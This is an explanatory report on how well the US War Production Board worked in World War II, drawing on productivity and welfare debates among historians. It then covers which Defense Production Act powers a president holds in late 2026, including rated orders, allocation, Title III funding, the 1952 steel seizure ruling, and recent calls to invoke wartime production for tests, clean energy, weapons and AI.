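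The best evidence that the Board mattered is the diversion of resources from civilian use, which was largely its work. Steel production rose by only 8 percent between 1941 and 1944, and refined copper production by about 1 percent. Industry could make seven times as many munitions from almost the same supply of these metals only if other users got much less, and the Board's limitation orders and allocations ensured that they did. Higher prices and taxes might also have pushed civilian buyers out of the market, but the government chose to hold prices down, so it needed another way to decide who went without.

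The timing is less favorable to the Controlled Materials Plan, the Board's most admired system. Munitions output almost quadrupled in 1942, when the Board was still relying on priority ratings that were breaking down. The plan took full effect only in July 1943, four months before production peaked. Output caught up with requirements soon afterwards, which may be partly because the plan worked, but the services had also cut their programs and many new plants had opened. The plan probably did more to direct metal to the right programs than to raise total output.

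Krug also gave the Board only part of the credit. The Army and Navy were mainly responsible for producing tanks, guns and ammunition, while the Board gave them priorities, materials and help with tools. It supervised trucks, rubber and textiles more directly because civilians needed them too. Synthetic rubber production rose from 8,383 long tons in 1941 to 753,111 in 1944, but the Board was only one cause of this increase, since the government had paid for most of the plants and private companies ran them.

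Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) gives the best measure of how much public money mattered. Field took an existing estimate of government investment in manufacturing and subtracted retired equipment. By his measure, government plants and machinery added about 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent by 1944.

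Firms also needed to know that someone would buy what they made. *The Private Sector Goes to War* (Herman 2026) reports that the Army sent out 186 requests for proposals in the summer of 1940 and got two replies. Companies had to pay for their own prototypes, and many thought the rules too costly to bother with. They became more willing once the government offered advances and promised to cover their costs. The historian Mark Wilson explains in *Creating Destruction*, a podcast episode from the British defense institute RUSI, that French and British orders had already given some of them a reason to expand. These examples show that guaranteed demand helped, but they do not isolate its effect, because the fall of France and new tax rules changed firms' incentives in the same months.

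### Did industry become more efficient?

Factories often make a product more cheaply as they gain experience with it, which economists call learning by doing. In peacetime the effect is hard to measure because a cheaper product also sells better, so higher output may be a result of lower costs rather than their cause. In wartime the government ordered mostly what the fighting required, whatever it cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used this as a natural experiment, with an unusually large dataset on military products. It found that unit costs fell a great deal, about half because of production experience and half because of technical progress that would have happened anyway.

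Aircraft factories with spare capacity used it to meet new orders. Those already stretched raised their productivity by improving production methods, giving more work to outside firms and reducing absenteeism.

Field accepts that unit costs fell but argues that manufacturing as a whole became less efficient. He measures efficiency by total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital. He calculates its growth as output growth minus 0.7 times labor growth minus 0.3 times capital growth.

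From 1941 to 1948, manufacturing capital, including government-owned capital, grew by 6.75 percent a year. That alone should have raised output by about 2 percent a year (0.3 × 6.75). But output per hour worked hardly rose, so manufacturers got much less from their capital. Total factor productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year, after rising by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) puts the fall at 3.7 percent a year for 1941–44.

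Costs can fall for every product while productivity falls overall, because factories keep changing what they make. In an invented example, a plant cuts the cost of a bomber from $100,000 to $60,000, then switches to a new model and cuts its cost from $300,000 to $180,000. If one new bomber is worth three old ones, the plant still spends $60,000 for the equivalent of an old bomber, the same as just before the switch. If the new one is worth only two, the cost is $90,000, and the plant is less efficient than it was just before the switch.

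The B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24. It flew farther, carried more and had a pressurized cabin, but only the government bought it, so there was no market price to measure how much better it was. Government statisticians assumed that munitions prices had stayed flat. Krug's production figures have a similar weakness, since they count a dollar's worth of B-29s as equal to a dollar's worth of B-24s.

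Field's estimates are open to the same criticism. He converts manufacturing output to constant prices using the prices of consumer goods, although munitions made up about 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944. He admits that his figures for individual war years are uncertain. His comparison of 1941 with 1948 is stronger because factories were mostly making civilian goods in both years. According to Field, the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds Field's book persuasive, though he grew up with the story of the production miracle.

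The Board was partly responsible for the decline in productivity. Field blames the sudden change of products above all, but also shortages, hoarding and factories that kept stopping for lack of materials. The Board's controls were supposed to solve these last three problems, but in 1942 its inflated priority ratings made some of them worse. Still, the government wanted weapons quickly and was willing to accept inefficiency, so the decline does not mean that the mobilization failed.

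### Business or government?

Herman credits business. He argues that Knudsen succeeded because he chose the most capable companies, persuaded the administration to drop its cumbersome purchasing rules and kept war production voluntary, so that the federal government "did not dictate what companies had to make". He also writes that American military production was approaching Germany's by Pearl Harbor. If so, the decisive work was done before Roosevelt created the Board.

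The production figures do not support that timing. Field calculates that when Japan attacked, the country had spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defense from 1940 until victory. In Krug's figures, 1941 accounts for almost the same share of munitions production from 1941 through 1944. War construction was more than twice as high in 1942 as in 1941. Herman is right that companies needed the tools and plants they had ordered before Pearl Harbor, but most of the building and nearly all of the output came later.

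Herman's claim about voluntary production is only partly true. Officials rarely forced a company to make a particular weapon, and typewriter firms and a jukebox maker did agree to make rifles. But the Board had the legal power to compel firms to accept war orders, and it stopped carmakers from making cars. A company barred from making its usual product is not completely free to refuse a war contract. The advances and cost-plus contracts that Herman praises were also government policies.

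Wilson gives more credit to public officials. He does not deny that business leaders mattered, but he thinks that both their admirers and their critics neglect the government and the military. In UNC Charlotte's *Historian's work focuses on World War II and the power of mobilization* (2016), he says that public officials were essential to financing and supervising the work. His book *Destructive Creation*, which the economic historian Taylor Jaworski (2017) reviews, traces much of the popular story about heroic businessmen to a wartime publicity campaign by companies and trade associations. The government also sent growing numbers of auditors and inspectors into factories, and many firms privately resented them.

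Wilson's evidence is strongest on who paid and who checked the work. It is weaker on whether public managers made production more efficient, because inspections that stop bad shipments can also slow production.

Paul Koistinen also thinks that government and business ran the mobilization together, but he is much more critical of the result. Hawley's (2006) review describes Koistinen's *Arsenal of World War II* as an attempt at the first comprehensive history of the subject since the 1940s. Koistinen argues that by 1943 the armed services and the largest corporations controlled the Board. In his view, the Controlled Materials Plan strengthened their alliance by giving most of the metal to the services, which passed it to their biggest contractors. He argues that Roosevelt could have chosen otherwise, and that a broader council, with labor and small business properly represented, could have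 planned production and the return to peace better.

Koistinen and Herman agree that corporate executives were at the center of the effort, but disagree about whether that was good for the country. Wilson's evidence complicates both accounts, since companies that complained about auditors and fought plant seizures were hardly running the government. But Koistinen mainly describes who made decisions in Washington, while Wilson describes what happened after a firm signed a contract, so both can be right. Koistinen's case is weakest on the alternative, because nobody tried the broader council he favors, and it might have argued for even longer than the Board did.

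### What it cost

Civilians lost mostly durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators. In 1939 prices, spending on durable goods fell from $6.0 billion in 1941 to $2.3 billion in 1944. Total consumer spending fell only from $69.7 billion to $68.3 billion, and people ate about as much as before. Krug could fairly say that American civilians were still better off than those of any other country at war.

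Robert Higgs, an economic historian, thinks even these figures are too favorable. Official price indexes did not account for black markets, lower quality or goods that had disappeared from shops. Using a price index that corrects for some of this, he finds that consumption per person fell by more than 6 percent between 1941 and 1943 and did not regain its 1941 level until after the war. It rose 18 percent in 1946. People also worked longer hours during the war, and the rate of disabling injuries in factories rose by more than 30 percent between 1940 and 1943. Higgs concludes that the wartime boom did not improve welfare, and that real prosperity began only when the war ended.

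Gropman, by contrast, says that consumer spending rose during the war in the United States but in no other major power. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. Gropman counts from 1939, when the country was still in the Depression, while Higgs counts from 1941, after two years of recovery. 1941 is the better baseline for judging the Board because the Board did not exist until January 1942.

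Higgs and Kuznets define success differently. Higgs measures it by what civilians could enjoy, and by that test most war production was a loss. Simon Kuznets, the economist who had led the Board's feasibility research, thought that in a struggle for survival victory should count as a goal alongside individual welfare, but only while the emergency lasted.

The value of the wartime investment is also in dispute. *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (Higgs 2004) reports that from 1942 to 1945 net government investment was $99.4 billion and net private investment was minus $6.2 billion, which means private firms were not replacing what wore out. Higgs argues that most of the government's investment had little value after the war. This is plainly true of warships and bombers, which the official accounts count as investment, but less true of factories. Field finds that government-owned capital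 still added about 32 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1948, though he thinks much of the equipment was too specialized to be worth that much.

Some of the waste was deliberate. In 1942 and 1943 officials set aircraft schedules higher than factories could meet, to push the builders and make sure they got enough materials. As a result, metal went to planes that nobody expected to be finished on time. Other waste came from bad forecasts. When military demand for cotton duck, the heavy cloth used for tents, fell in early 1944, mills moved their looms to other fabrics. Demand then rose again, and the Board had to order suitable looms back into duck production.

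War contracts also went overwhelmingly to big firms. The 100 largest held 71 percent by the end of 1942, though they did less of the work than that because they passed a good deal of it to subcontractors. Wilson thinks historians have underrated these smaller firms. Jaworski agrees but notes that economic historians still need to measure their contribution. Big companies probably gained more than their share of the work suggests, since they also dealt directly with the government and could often buy the public plants they had been running. American Affairs defends this arrangement because the government took the risk that a plant would be worthless in peacetime, which private firms had refused to take.

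The Board also kept some controls after the reason for them had weakened. It did not revoke the gold mine order until June 1945, although few of the miners had moved to copper. The aluminum controls are harder to judge. By mid-1944 the country had so much aluminum that producers were cutting back, and by the last quarter they were making about a third less than in the first. The Board relaxed its aluminum order in July but still allotted the metal, and manufacturers who wanted to make pans again could reasonably complain. But if officials had dismantled the system that summer, they would have had to rebuild it during the German offensive.

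## Which of these powers does a US president hold today?

A US president can still put defense orders ahead of civilian ones, allocate scarce materials, pay companies to expand production and make them answer questions. These powers come from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress let the Act's general powers to fix prices and requisition property lapse in 1953. The Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

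### What Congress brought back in 1950

Truman signed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded South Korea. Most of the wartime controls had ended by then. The Council on Foreign Relations and *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, describe the law as modeled on the War Powers Acts that Roosevelt had used.

In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a Hudson Institute report, Schadlow quotes a statement, apparently Truman's, that the law would help manufacturers get "the steel, aluminum, copper, and other materials they need". The wartime Controlled Materials Plan covered the same three metals, and Truman's officials revived it in 1951.

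The original Act had seven titles, or parts:

| Title | Power in 1950 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority ratings and allocation | In force |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans and purchases to expand production | In force |
| IV | Price and wage ceilings | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Limits on consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
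| VII | General provisions, including information gathering and voluntary agreements | In force, with some permanent sections |

The list of lapsed titles comes from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. According to Bell's Army history, *Defense Production Act 1950-2020*, Congress had to renew the original powers every year and began limiting them before those titles lapsed, while the Korean War was still going on. Congress later added a section that rules out wage and price controls unless it approves them by joint resolution.

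The president kept some powers to seize factories after the loss of Title II. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can place a compulsory order for military goods and take over the plant of a company that refuses it. A law descended from section 120 of the 1916 act, which Nelson could use during World War II, gives the president much the same power in war or when war is imminent. Neither law gives the president the Board's broader power to requisition idle machines and stocks of material.

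### How a rated order works now

Presidents delegate most of this work. In Executive Order 13603 of 2012, Barack Obama divided the Title I powers among six departments by subject. Agriculture got food, for example, and Commerce got most industrial goods. The Commerce Department's rules, called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, let the Defense Department rate its own contracts.

Today's system has only two ratings, DO and DX, while the Board ended up with more than a dozen. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense decides which few programs get DX. The buyer writes the rating on the order, along with a program code, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the rules apply to the supplier.

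Suppose a company can make 100 valves a month and has promised 90 of its June valves to an oil company. A shipyard then sends a DO order for 50 valves for a Navy ship, and a missile contractor sends a DX order for 30, both due in June. The valve maker must fill both orders, which leaves 20 valves for the oil company and delays the other 70. The Act protects the valve maker if the oil company sues over the delay.

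The valve maker has 15 working days to accept or reject the DO order and 10 for the DX order. It can refuse if the buyer will not accept its normal terms of sale, but not because it has already promised the valves to an unrated customer. If it cannot meet the date even after rescheduling other work, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not charge more than it would for a similar unrated order. When it buys castings for the rated valves, it must put the same ratings on those orders, as contractors did during the war.

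A rated order does not automatically go to the front of the queue. If the shipyard had wanted its valves in September and the company had room then, the oil company would have got its June valves on time. The rules also fix a problem the Board had with equally rated orders. Wartime copper mills filled them by the date they arrived, but now the one due first takes precedence.

A rating still puts no limit on how much a buyer can order, so priority inflation could return if rated orders exceeded capacity. This is unlikely for most suppliers, because the military buys a small part of what they make. It is more likely for munitions, where the government is often the main customer and a rating mostly moves one military order ahead of another.

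The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, so this part of the Board's system is now routine. Willfully breaking the rules is still a crime with the same maximum penalties as in 1942, though inflation has made the $10,000 fine far less of a burden for a large company.

### Allocation

The allocation power is also still in Title I, and on paper it covers much of what the Board did. The Commerce Department can make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, limit how much of a material a user may have for a given purpose, or order a company to stop or reduce production of an item, which is what the Board's limitation orders did.

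Congress, however, lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met otherwise without significant disruption and hardship for civilians. A ban like the one on cars in 1942 would probably require such a finding. Commerce Department rules also limit allocation to cases where priority ratings would not be enough, and they exclude rationing at the retail level.

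The government used the Act's allocation power during the pandemic. Accounts often describe that power as unused since the Cold War, which seems right for industrial materials. In March 2020 Trump gave the health department Title I authority to stop the hoarding of medical supplies (Spoehr 2020, *Defense Production Act*). The next month the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to keep certain masks, respirators and surgical gloves in the country by requiring exporters to get its approval before shipping them.

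FEMA controlled exports of a few products, a much smaller job than dividing the country's steel every quarter. A president who wanted to allocate steel that way today would have the legal power, subject to the finding, but few officials with experience of doing it.

### Loans and purchases

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government do some of what the Defense Plant Corporation did during the war. The government can lend money, guarantee loans, promise to buy a product before anyone makes it, or pay for equipment in private factories. The president must normally first determine that the product is essential to national defense and that industry would not supply enough of it in time without help.

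Recent awards vary widely in size and subject. In September 2026 the Defense Department announced $11.4 million for a California company that makes amplifiers for satellites, according to a release reposted by Newsroom America. In October the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money to expand oil production, storage and logistics at refineries.

These are small sums next to what the Defense Plant Corporation spent. Congress has to appropriate the money, so a president cannot use Title III to build a new industry on his own authority.

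### Information and voluntary agreements

Title VII lets the government require companies to provide information about their production and supply chains, and subpoena those that refuse. In November 2026 the Defense and Commerce Departments announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back 3D printing in defense work. Joe Biden used the Act in 2023 to impose reporting requirements on AI developers.

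Title VII also allows voluntary agreements among competitors, who normally risk an antitrust suit if they meet to divide up work or share production data. Section 708 of the Act gives them a defense if they act under an agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. The Attorney General must find, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. The Maritime Administration has used such agreements to secure commercial ships for military use, and FEMA sponsored one for medical supplies in 2020. The carmakers' wartime council cooperated in a similar way.

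The president must make a finding before the government can begin this process. Trump made one for munitions on 11 June 2026, during the war with Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes his finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", which is almost exactly the wording of section 708. The finding allowed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to seek agreements with industry.

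Trump did not order factories to make weapons, though headlines such as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* could suggest that he did. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026), his memorandum cited "systemic constraints" in the munitions industry, and he told Hegseth to make "voluntary agreements and plans of action". Bloomberg Government said it was unclear what these would achieve beyond the administration's existing talks with companies such as Lockheed Martin. The most likely gain is that rival suppliers could coordinate openly on parts they all need, such as rocket motors. An agreement cannot bind a company that declines to join, and it does not pay for new capacity.

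### What counts as national defense

The president can use the Act only for "national defense". In 1950 that term mainly covered the armed forces, atomic energy and military aid to allies. Congress has since added energy production, space, emergency preparedness, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Presidents have used this broad authority for very different programs, from missile production to deliveries of baby formula (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Biden used the Act for clean energy, and Trump has used it for minerals and fossil fuels. In October 2026, Trump formally determined that shortfalls in energy production put national defense at risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

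Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the Act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning* makes a similar complaint about presidents of both parties. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, accepts the Act where markets leave a real security gap, but its *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* argues that opportunistic uses reward political connections instead of productivity.

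The critics are right that the term now excludes very little, but Congress is partly responsible. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the law itself gives renewable energy that status, so Biden did not invent the connection. The way officials spend the money better supports the worry about favoritism. Twelve days before the 2026 midterm elections, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest award would go to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. That does not prove the pipeline was a bad choice, but a loose definition makes it hard for anyone outside the administration to show that it was.

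Supporters of a stronger Act have the opposite complaint. Dodge (2024), writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that most agencies have failed to use the Act's powers effectively. Schadlow finds that the Defense Department offices that administer the Act are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects. Both sides could be right, since a small office with a vague mandate may well do too little in some industries and the wrong things in others.

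### The steel seizure of 1952

The steelworkers' union called a strike over wages for 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman thought the country could not do without steel even briefly. On 8 April he signed Executive Order 10340, directing Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said he would accept its decision. Congress did nothing, and the companies sued.

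Truman had a requisition power because Title II was still in force. His lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions and called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. They relied instead on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

On 2 June 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected allowing seizures to stop strikes. Truman's role as commander in chief did not give him the power either, because keeping labor disputes from stopping production was, Black wrote, "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

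Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, thought Truman had acted reasonably to keep steel flowing to the troops until Congress could decide. This is a serious argument, because a war may require action before Congress is ready to act. But in this case Congress had already decided how the government should obtain property and handle strikes, and Truman chose another way.

Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

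1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and whatever Congress can give him.
2. **Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on events.
3. **Congress has opposed it, openly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and denies it to Congress.

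Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. The Board's priority and allocation orders, which rested on section 2(a), would have been in the first.

### Could a president create a new Board by order?

A president could sign an order much like Executive Order 9024, appointing a chairman and a board of cabinet members and telling federal departments to follow the chairman's policies on buying and production, as long as those policies stayed within the law. The president could also delegate powers under the Defense Production Act to officials on the board. Truman had firmer support for setting up such a body than a president would have from the Constitution alone, because in 1950 Congress expressly let him create new agencies to carry out the Act. He set up the Defense Production Administration in January 1951.

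But the order would give the chairman no new power over private companies. His ratings and allocations would be legally secure only where they met the conditions of Title I. Price controls would fall into Jackson's third category, because Congress has barred them without its approval. A general program of requisition probably would too, since Congress once granted that power and then let it lapse. The president's lawyers could argue that letting a law expire does not amount to forbidding what it allowed. If a court agreed, the case would fall in the twilight zone, where the president could still lose.

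Funding would also be a problem. Under federal law, an agency that has existed for more than a year generally cannot pay its expenses from other agencies' funds unless Congress has specifically approved it. Roosevelt had the First War Powers Act and a Congress that was appropriating tens of billions of dollars for the war.

The closest thing in current law to the War Production Board is the Defense Production Act Committee, which Congress created in 2009, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. Its members come from the departments that hold the Act's powers, and it has no chairman who can overrule them. FEMA coordinates the programs across the government, but Schadlow thinks that role is increasingly misplaced at a disaster agency. Dodge wants to turn the committee into a real planning body, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Civilian Mobilization Under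 the Defense Production Act*.

### Until 11 December 2026

Congress has never made the main powers of the Defense Production Act permanent. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, with lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September.

A bill that a House committee approved in April, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make larger changes. It would extend the Act by five years and revise many of its provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In June, members of Congress tried to attach changes to the annual defense bill. One amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would limit control of a material's general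 distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. Another, from Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama, would only move the expiry date to 30 September 2031 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

Congress settled for a shorter extension, which continues the powers on their old terms for ten more weeks. Section 2004 of the stopgap spending law, as the U.S. Congress printed it on 1 September, replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and changes nothing else in the Act. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on 2 September.

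The Congressional Research Service notes that four sections of the Act have no expiry date: the bar on price controls, the protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, the rules on voluntary agreements, and the government's review of foreign investments. Hegseth could therefore still seek munitions agreements under the June finding after 11 December, even if Congress let the rest of the Act lapse.

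The military could probably keep rating its orders too. During the lapse of 1990–91, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which relied on the older statutes about compulsory military orders. Those statutes would be of little use for baby formula or refineries.

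## Who has called for a new wartime production effort, and for which technologies?

Joe Biden made the clearest recent call for a new War Production Board in 2020, when as a presidential candidate he wanted one for coronavirus tests. Politicians, officials and writers have also invoked the wartime effort for ventilators, clean energy, weapons and AI, but few name the Board. Some want to use the powers in the Defense Production Act, and others mainly want wartime urgency. Writers on AI usually cite the Manhattan Project, the secret atomic bomb program, which the government ran very differently from the Board.

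### Coronavirus tests

Trump had left it to the states to obtain tests. In a spring 2020 statement (News-Photos-Features, *Biden*), Biden complained that the United States was testing fewer people per head than Italy, Canada or Germany. He had repeatedly urged Trump to create a Pandemic Testing Board, just as Roosevelt had created the War Production Board to scale up "the production and allocation of equipment and supplies". His campaign plan, which the White House's *COVID-19* page later repeated, included the line "Stand up a Pandemic Testing Board like Roosevelt's War Production Board." The board would help produce and distribute tens of millions of tests.

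The best argument for Biden's proposal was that the states could not coordinate supply on their own. "We can't have every state doing this on their own," Mina, a Harvard scientist, told the trade news site MedTech Dive. But it was never clear which of the War Production Board's powers Biden wanted to copy. CNN (2020) explained the comparison by citing the conversion of peacetime factories, MedTech Dive cited the control of procurement and industrial production, and Biden himself had mentioned allocation. Each of these jobs requires different legal authority.

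Biden signed an order creating the testing board on 21 January 2021. A year later, ProPublica's *Whatever Happened to Biden’s Pandemic Testing Board* found no press releases, hearings or announcements from it. White House officials would not say who sat on it. The health department replied that the board met regularly, had separate supply and policy groups, and served as a "forum" where agencies could share problems and lessons. Brett Giroir, who had run testing under Trump, said he knew little about it.

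ProPublica accepted that the board's results mattered more than its meetings, but the results were not good either. In October 2021 White House officials reportedly disregarded a proposal from testing experts to mail rapid tests to Americans before the holidays. They changed their minds in December, and the tests were arriving as the omicron wave receded. Congress had set aside about $48 billion for testing and related work in each of two years, so money was not the obstacle.

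As the health department described it, the testing board was closer to the Advisory Commission of 1940 than to the War Production Board of 1942. It gave agencies a place to talk but had no chairman whose decisions they had to follow.

### Ventilators and vaccines

The carmakers' production of ventilators was the nearest thing to wartime conversion. In March 2020 Trump directed his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the national security lawyer Jamie Baker explains that neither General Motors nor Ford normally made medical devices, so each worked with a company that did. General Motors and its partner, Ventec, delivered 30,000 ventilators to the government by the end of August. As with Chrysler's tanks,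 the government wanted the carmaker for its experience of mass production and got the design from someone else.

It is hard to say how much the compulsion mattered. Baker writes that Trump used the Act "ostensibly" to compel businesses, and he finds the law unclear on whether the government can force a company to accept an order for something it doesn't usually make. The Commerce Department's rules can support either answer, and officials seem to have decided case by case. The Board had less need to settle the question because it could take away a firm's usual business and wait for the firm to look for war work.

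People who knew the Act well urged Trump to use all of it in March 2020. By mid-July CNN judged that he had made "only sparing use" of it, while health workers still lacked masks and gowns. In the second half of the year his administration used priority ratings 18 times to get raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments.

Biden promised to put the country on a "war time" footing, and he did more on this than on the testing board. His administration used priority ratings under the Defense Production Act to help Merck make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and it put Title III money into factories for tests and rubber gloves. Baker calls this "friendly" use, because officials worked out with companies what they needed and warned them before using the Act.

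The most careful general assessment, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* (Cecire, 2025), is less favorable. According to Cecire, the pandemic was the first time since the Korean War that the government had used the Act for anything approaching national mobilization. He finds that officials applied it inconsistently and left state and local governments confused. Federal officials also reportedly intervened in supplies that states and private buyers had arranged for themselves. The health department lacked contracting staff, as Schadlow notes, and ran into many problems using its powers.

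During the pandemic, the White House in practice took over coordinating the Defense Production Act from FEMA, and Biden appointed a supply chain coordinator whose office grew into a White House council. Cecire suggests a more permanent and better coordinated structure. This is less than a new War Production Board, but it would address the failure the testing board was meant to fix.

### Clean energy

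Supporters of large-scale climate action have used the wartime comparison mostly to convey the scale of the effort they want. In February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey introduced a Green New Deal resolution calling for a national mobilization on a scale not seen since World War II and the New Deal. The resolution would not have created an agency or any new powers. In March the Senate voted 57 to 0 against taking it up, with most Democrats voting "present".

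In 2022 Biden authorized the Energy Department to use the Defense Production Act to expand production of solar panels, transformers and other equipment for clean energy and the grid. The department expected lower energy costs and greater security, and Schadlow quotes a climate group that hoped for a rapid increase in manufacturing. Biden borrowed only the part of the wartime program that paid for new capacity. He did not issue anything like the limitation orders, which freed metal for weapons.

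Opponents have objected to such uses of the Act for decades. In 2001 Senator Phil Gramm called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". He feared that officials would invoke national security to escape problems their own policies had caused, and cited California's energy shortage as an example. When the Navy under Barack Obama used the Act to put $30 million into biofuels, Senator John McCain called it an "alarming departure from the traditional use of this authority".

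Congress's decision to count energy as national defense answers McCain's objection better than Gramm's, which was about motives. Neither side has much evidence on results. Schadlow finds that awards have helped individual companies, but almost nobody has studied whether they strengthened whole industries.

### Weapons

On 7 November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a Wartime Production Unit. Its name resembles the War Production Board's, but he never mentions the Board in the speech, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*. He calls the present "a 1939 moment or hopefully a 1981 moment" and promises an "arsenal of freedom", an echo of Roosevelt's "arsenal of democracy".

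He also opened by attacking "one of the world's last bastions of central planning", meaning the Pentagon's own bureaucracy. He then admitted taking the passage from a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave on 10 September 2001.

The Unit is a team of negotiators and production experts inside the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. It grew out of an office that studied production bottlenecks. It aims to bargain with a contractor over everything the company sells to the department instead of one program at a time. If a company is late with one missile and hopes to sell the government another, the negotiators can discuss both together. The department tried this first on munitions and plans to extend it to all its programs, according to its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*.

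Hegseth's approach resembles the wartime one in two ways. He wants bigger and longer contracts so that companies will risk expanding, and the lack of firm orders was one of the carmakers' complaints in 1941. He is also bringing in former industry executives to advise on production, much as Nelson relied on his dollar-a-year men, and the same complaint about divided loyalties could apply to these advisers.

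In the Second World War the government paid for most new plants, but Hegseth told companies to invest their own money "rather than saddling taxpayers with every cost". Although the department's strategy lets its executives use purchase guarantees, low-interest loans and loan guarantees, he is asking firms to carry much of the risk that Roosevelt's officials took off them. If they refuse, he said, the department is ready to use the president's legal authorities to get "anything and everything" it needs to fight. That threat is the closest he came to the Board's approach, since its requisition power also worked largely as a threat.

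Much has happened since, though it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the Unit. In June 2026 Michael Cadenazzi, the department's head of industrial base policy, said he wanted voluntary agreements that would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). In August the department gave contractors 21 days to submit plans for faster production (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans*). By 21 September it had still not disclosed what they proposed (Oliverio, *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*). In October it signed a framework agreement with BAE Systems for up to 25,000 kits a year that turn unguided rockets into guided ones (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, BAE sign deal for up to 25,000 precision-guided munition kits*).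 That figure is a maximum, so the agreement does not yet show that output has risen.

A parallel to wartime production came in November 2026, when defense officials held preliminary talks with General Motors, Ford and the parts maker Magna about drone components. *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford* (Betz, 2026) reports that profit margins were an obstacle. Ford confirmed that it had discussed vehicles and other defense products, according to *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles* (Gomes, 2026). By 25 November nobody had signed a deal, and neither carmaker would assemble complete drones, according to *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026).

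Carmakers in 2026 can turn down war work if building cars is more profitable, a choice they did not have in February 1942, when they could no longer build cars.

### The production powers and AI

Baker's main subject in 2021 was AI, and he used the pandemic as an example of what happens when a government has to learn a law during a crisis. He concedes that Congress drafted the Act "with steel and tanks in mind" but argues that it already covers the chips, computing power, data and skilled people that AI needs.

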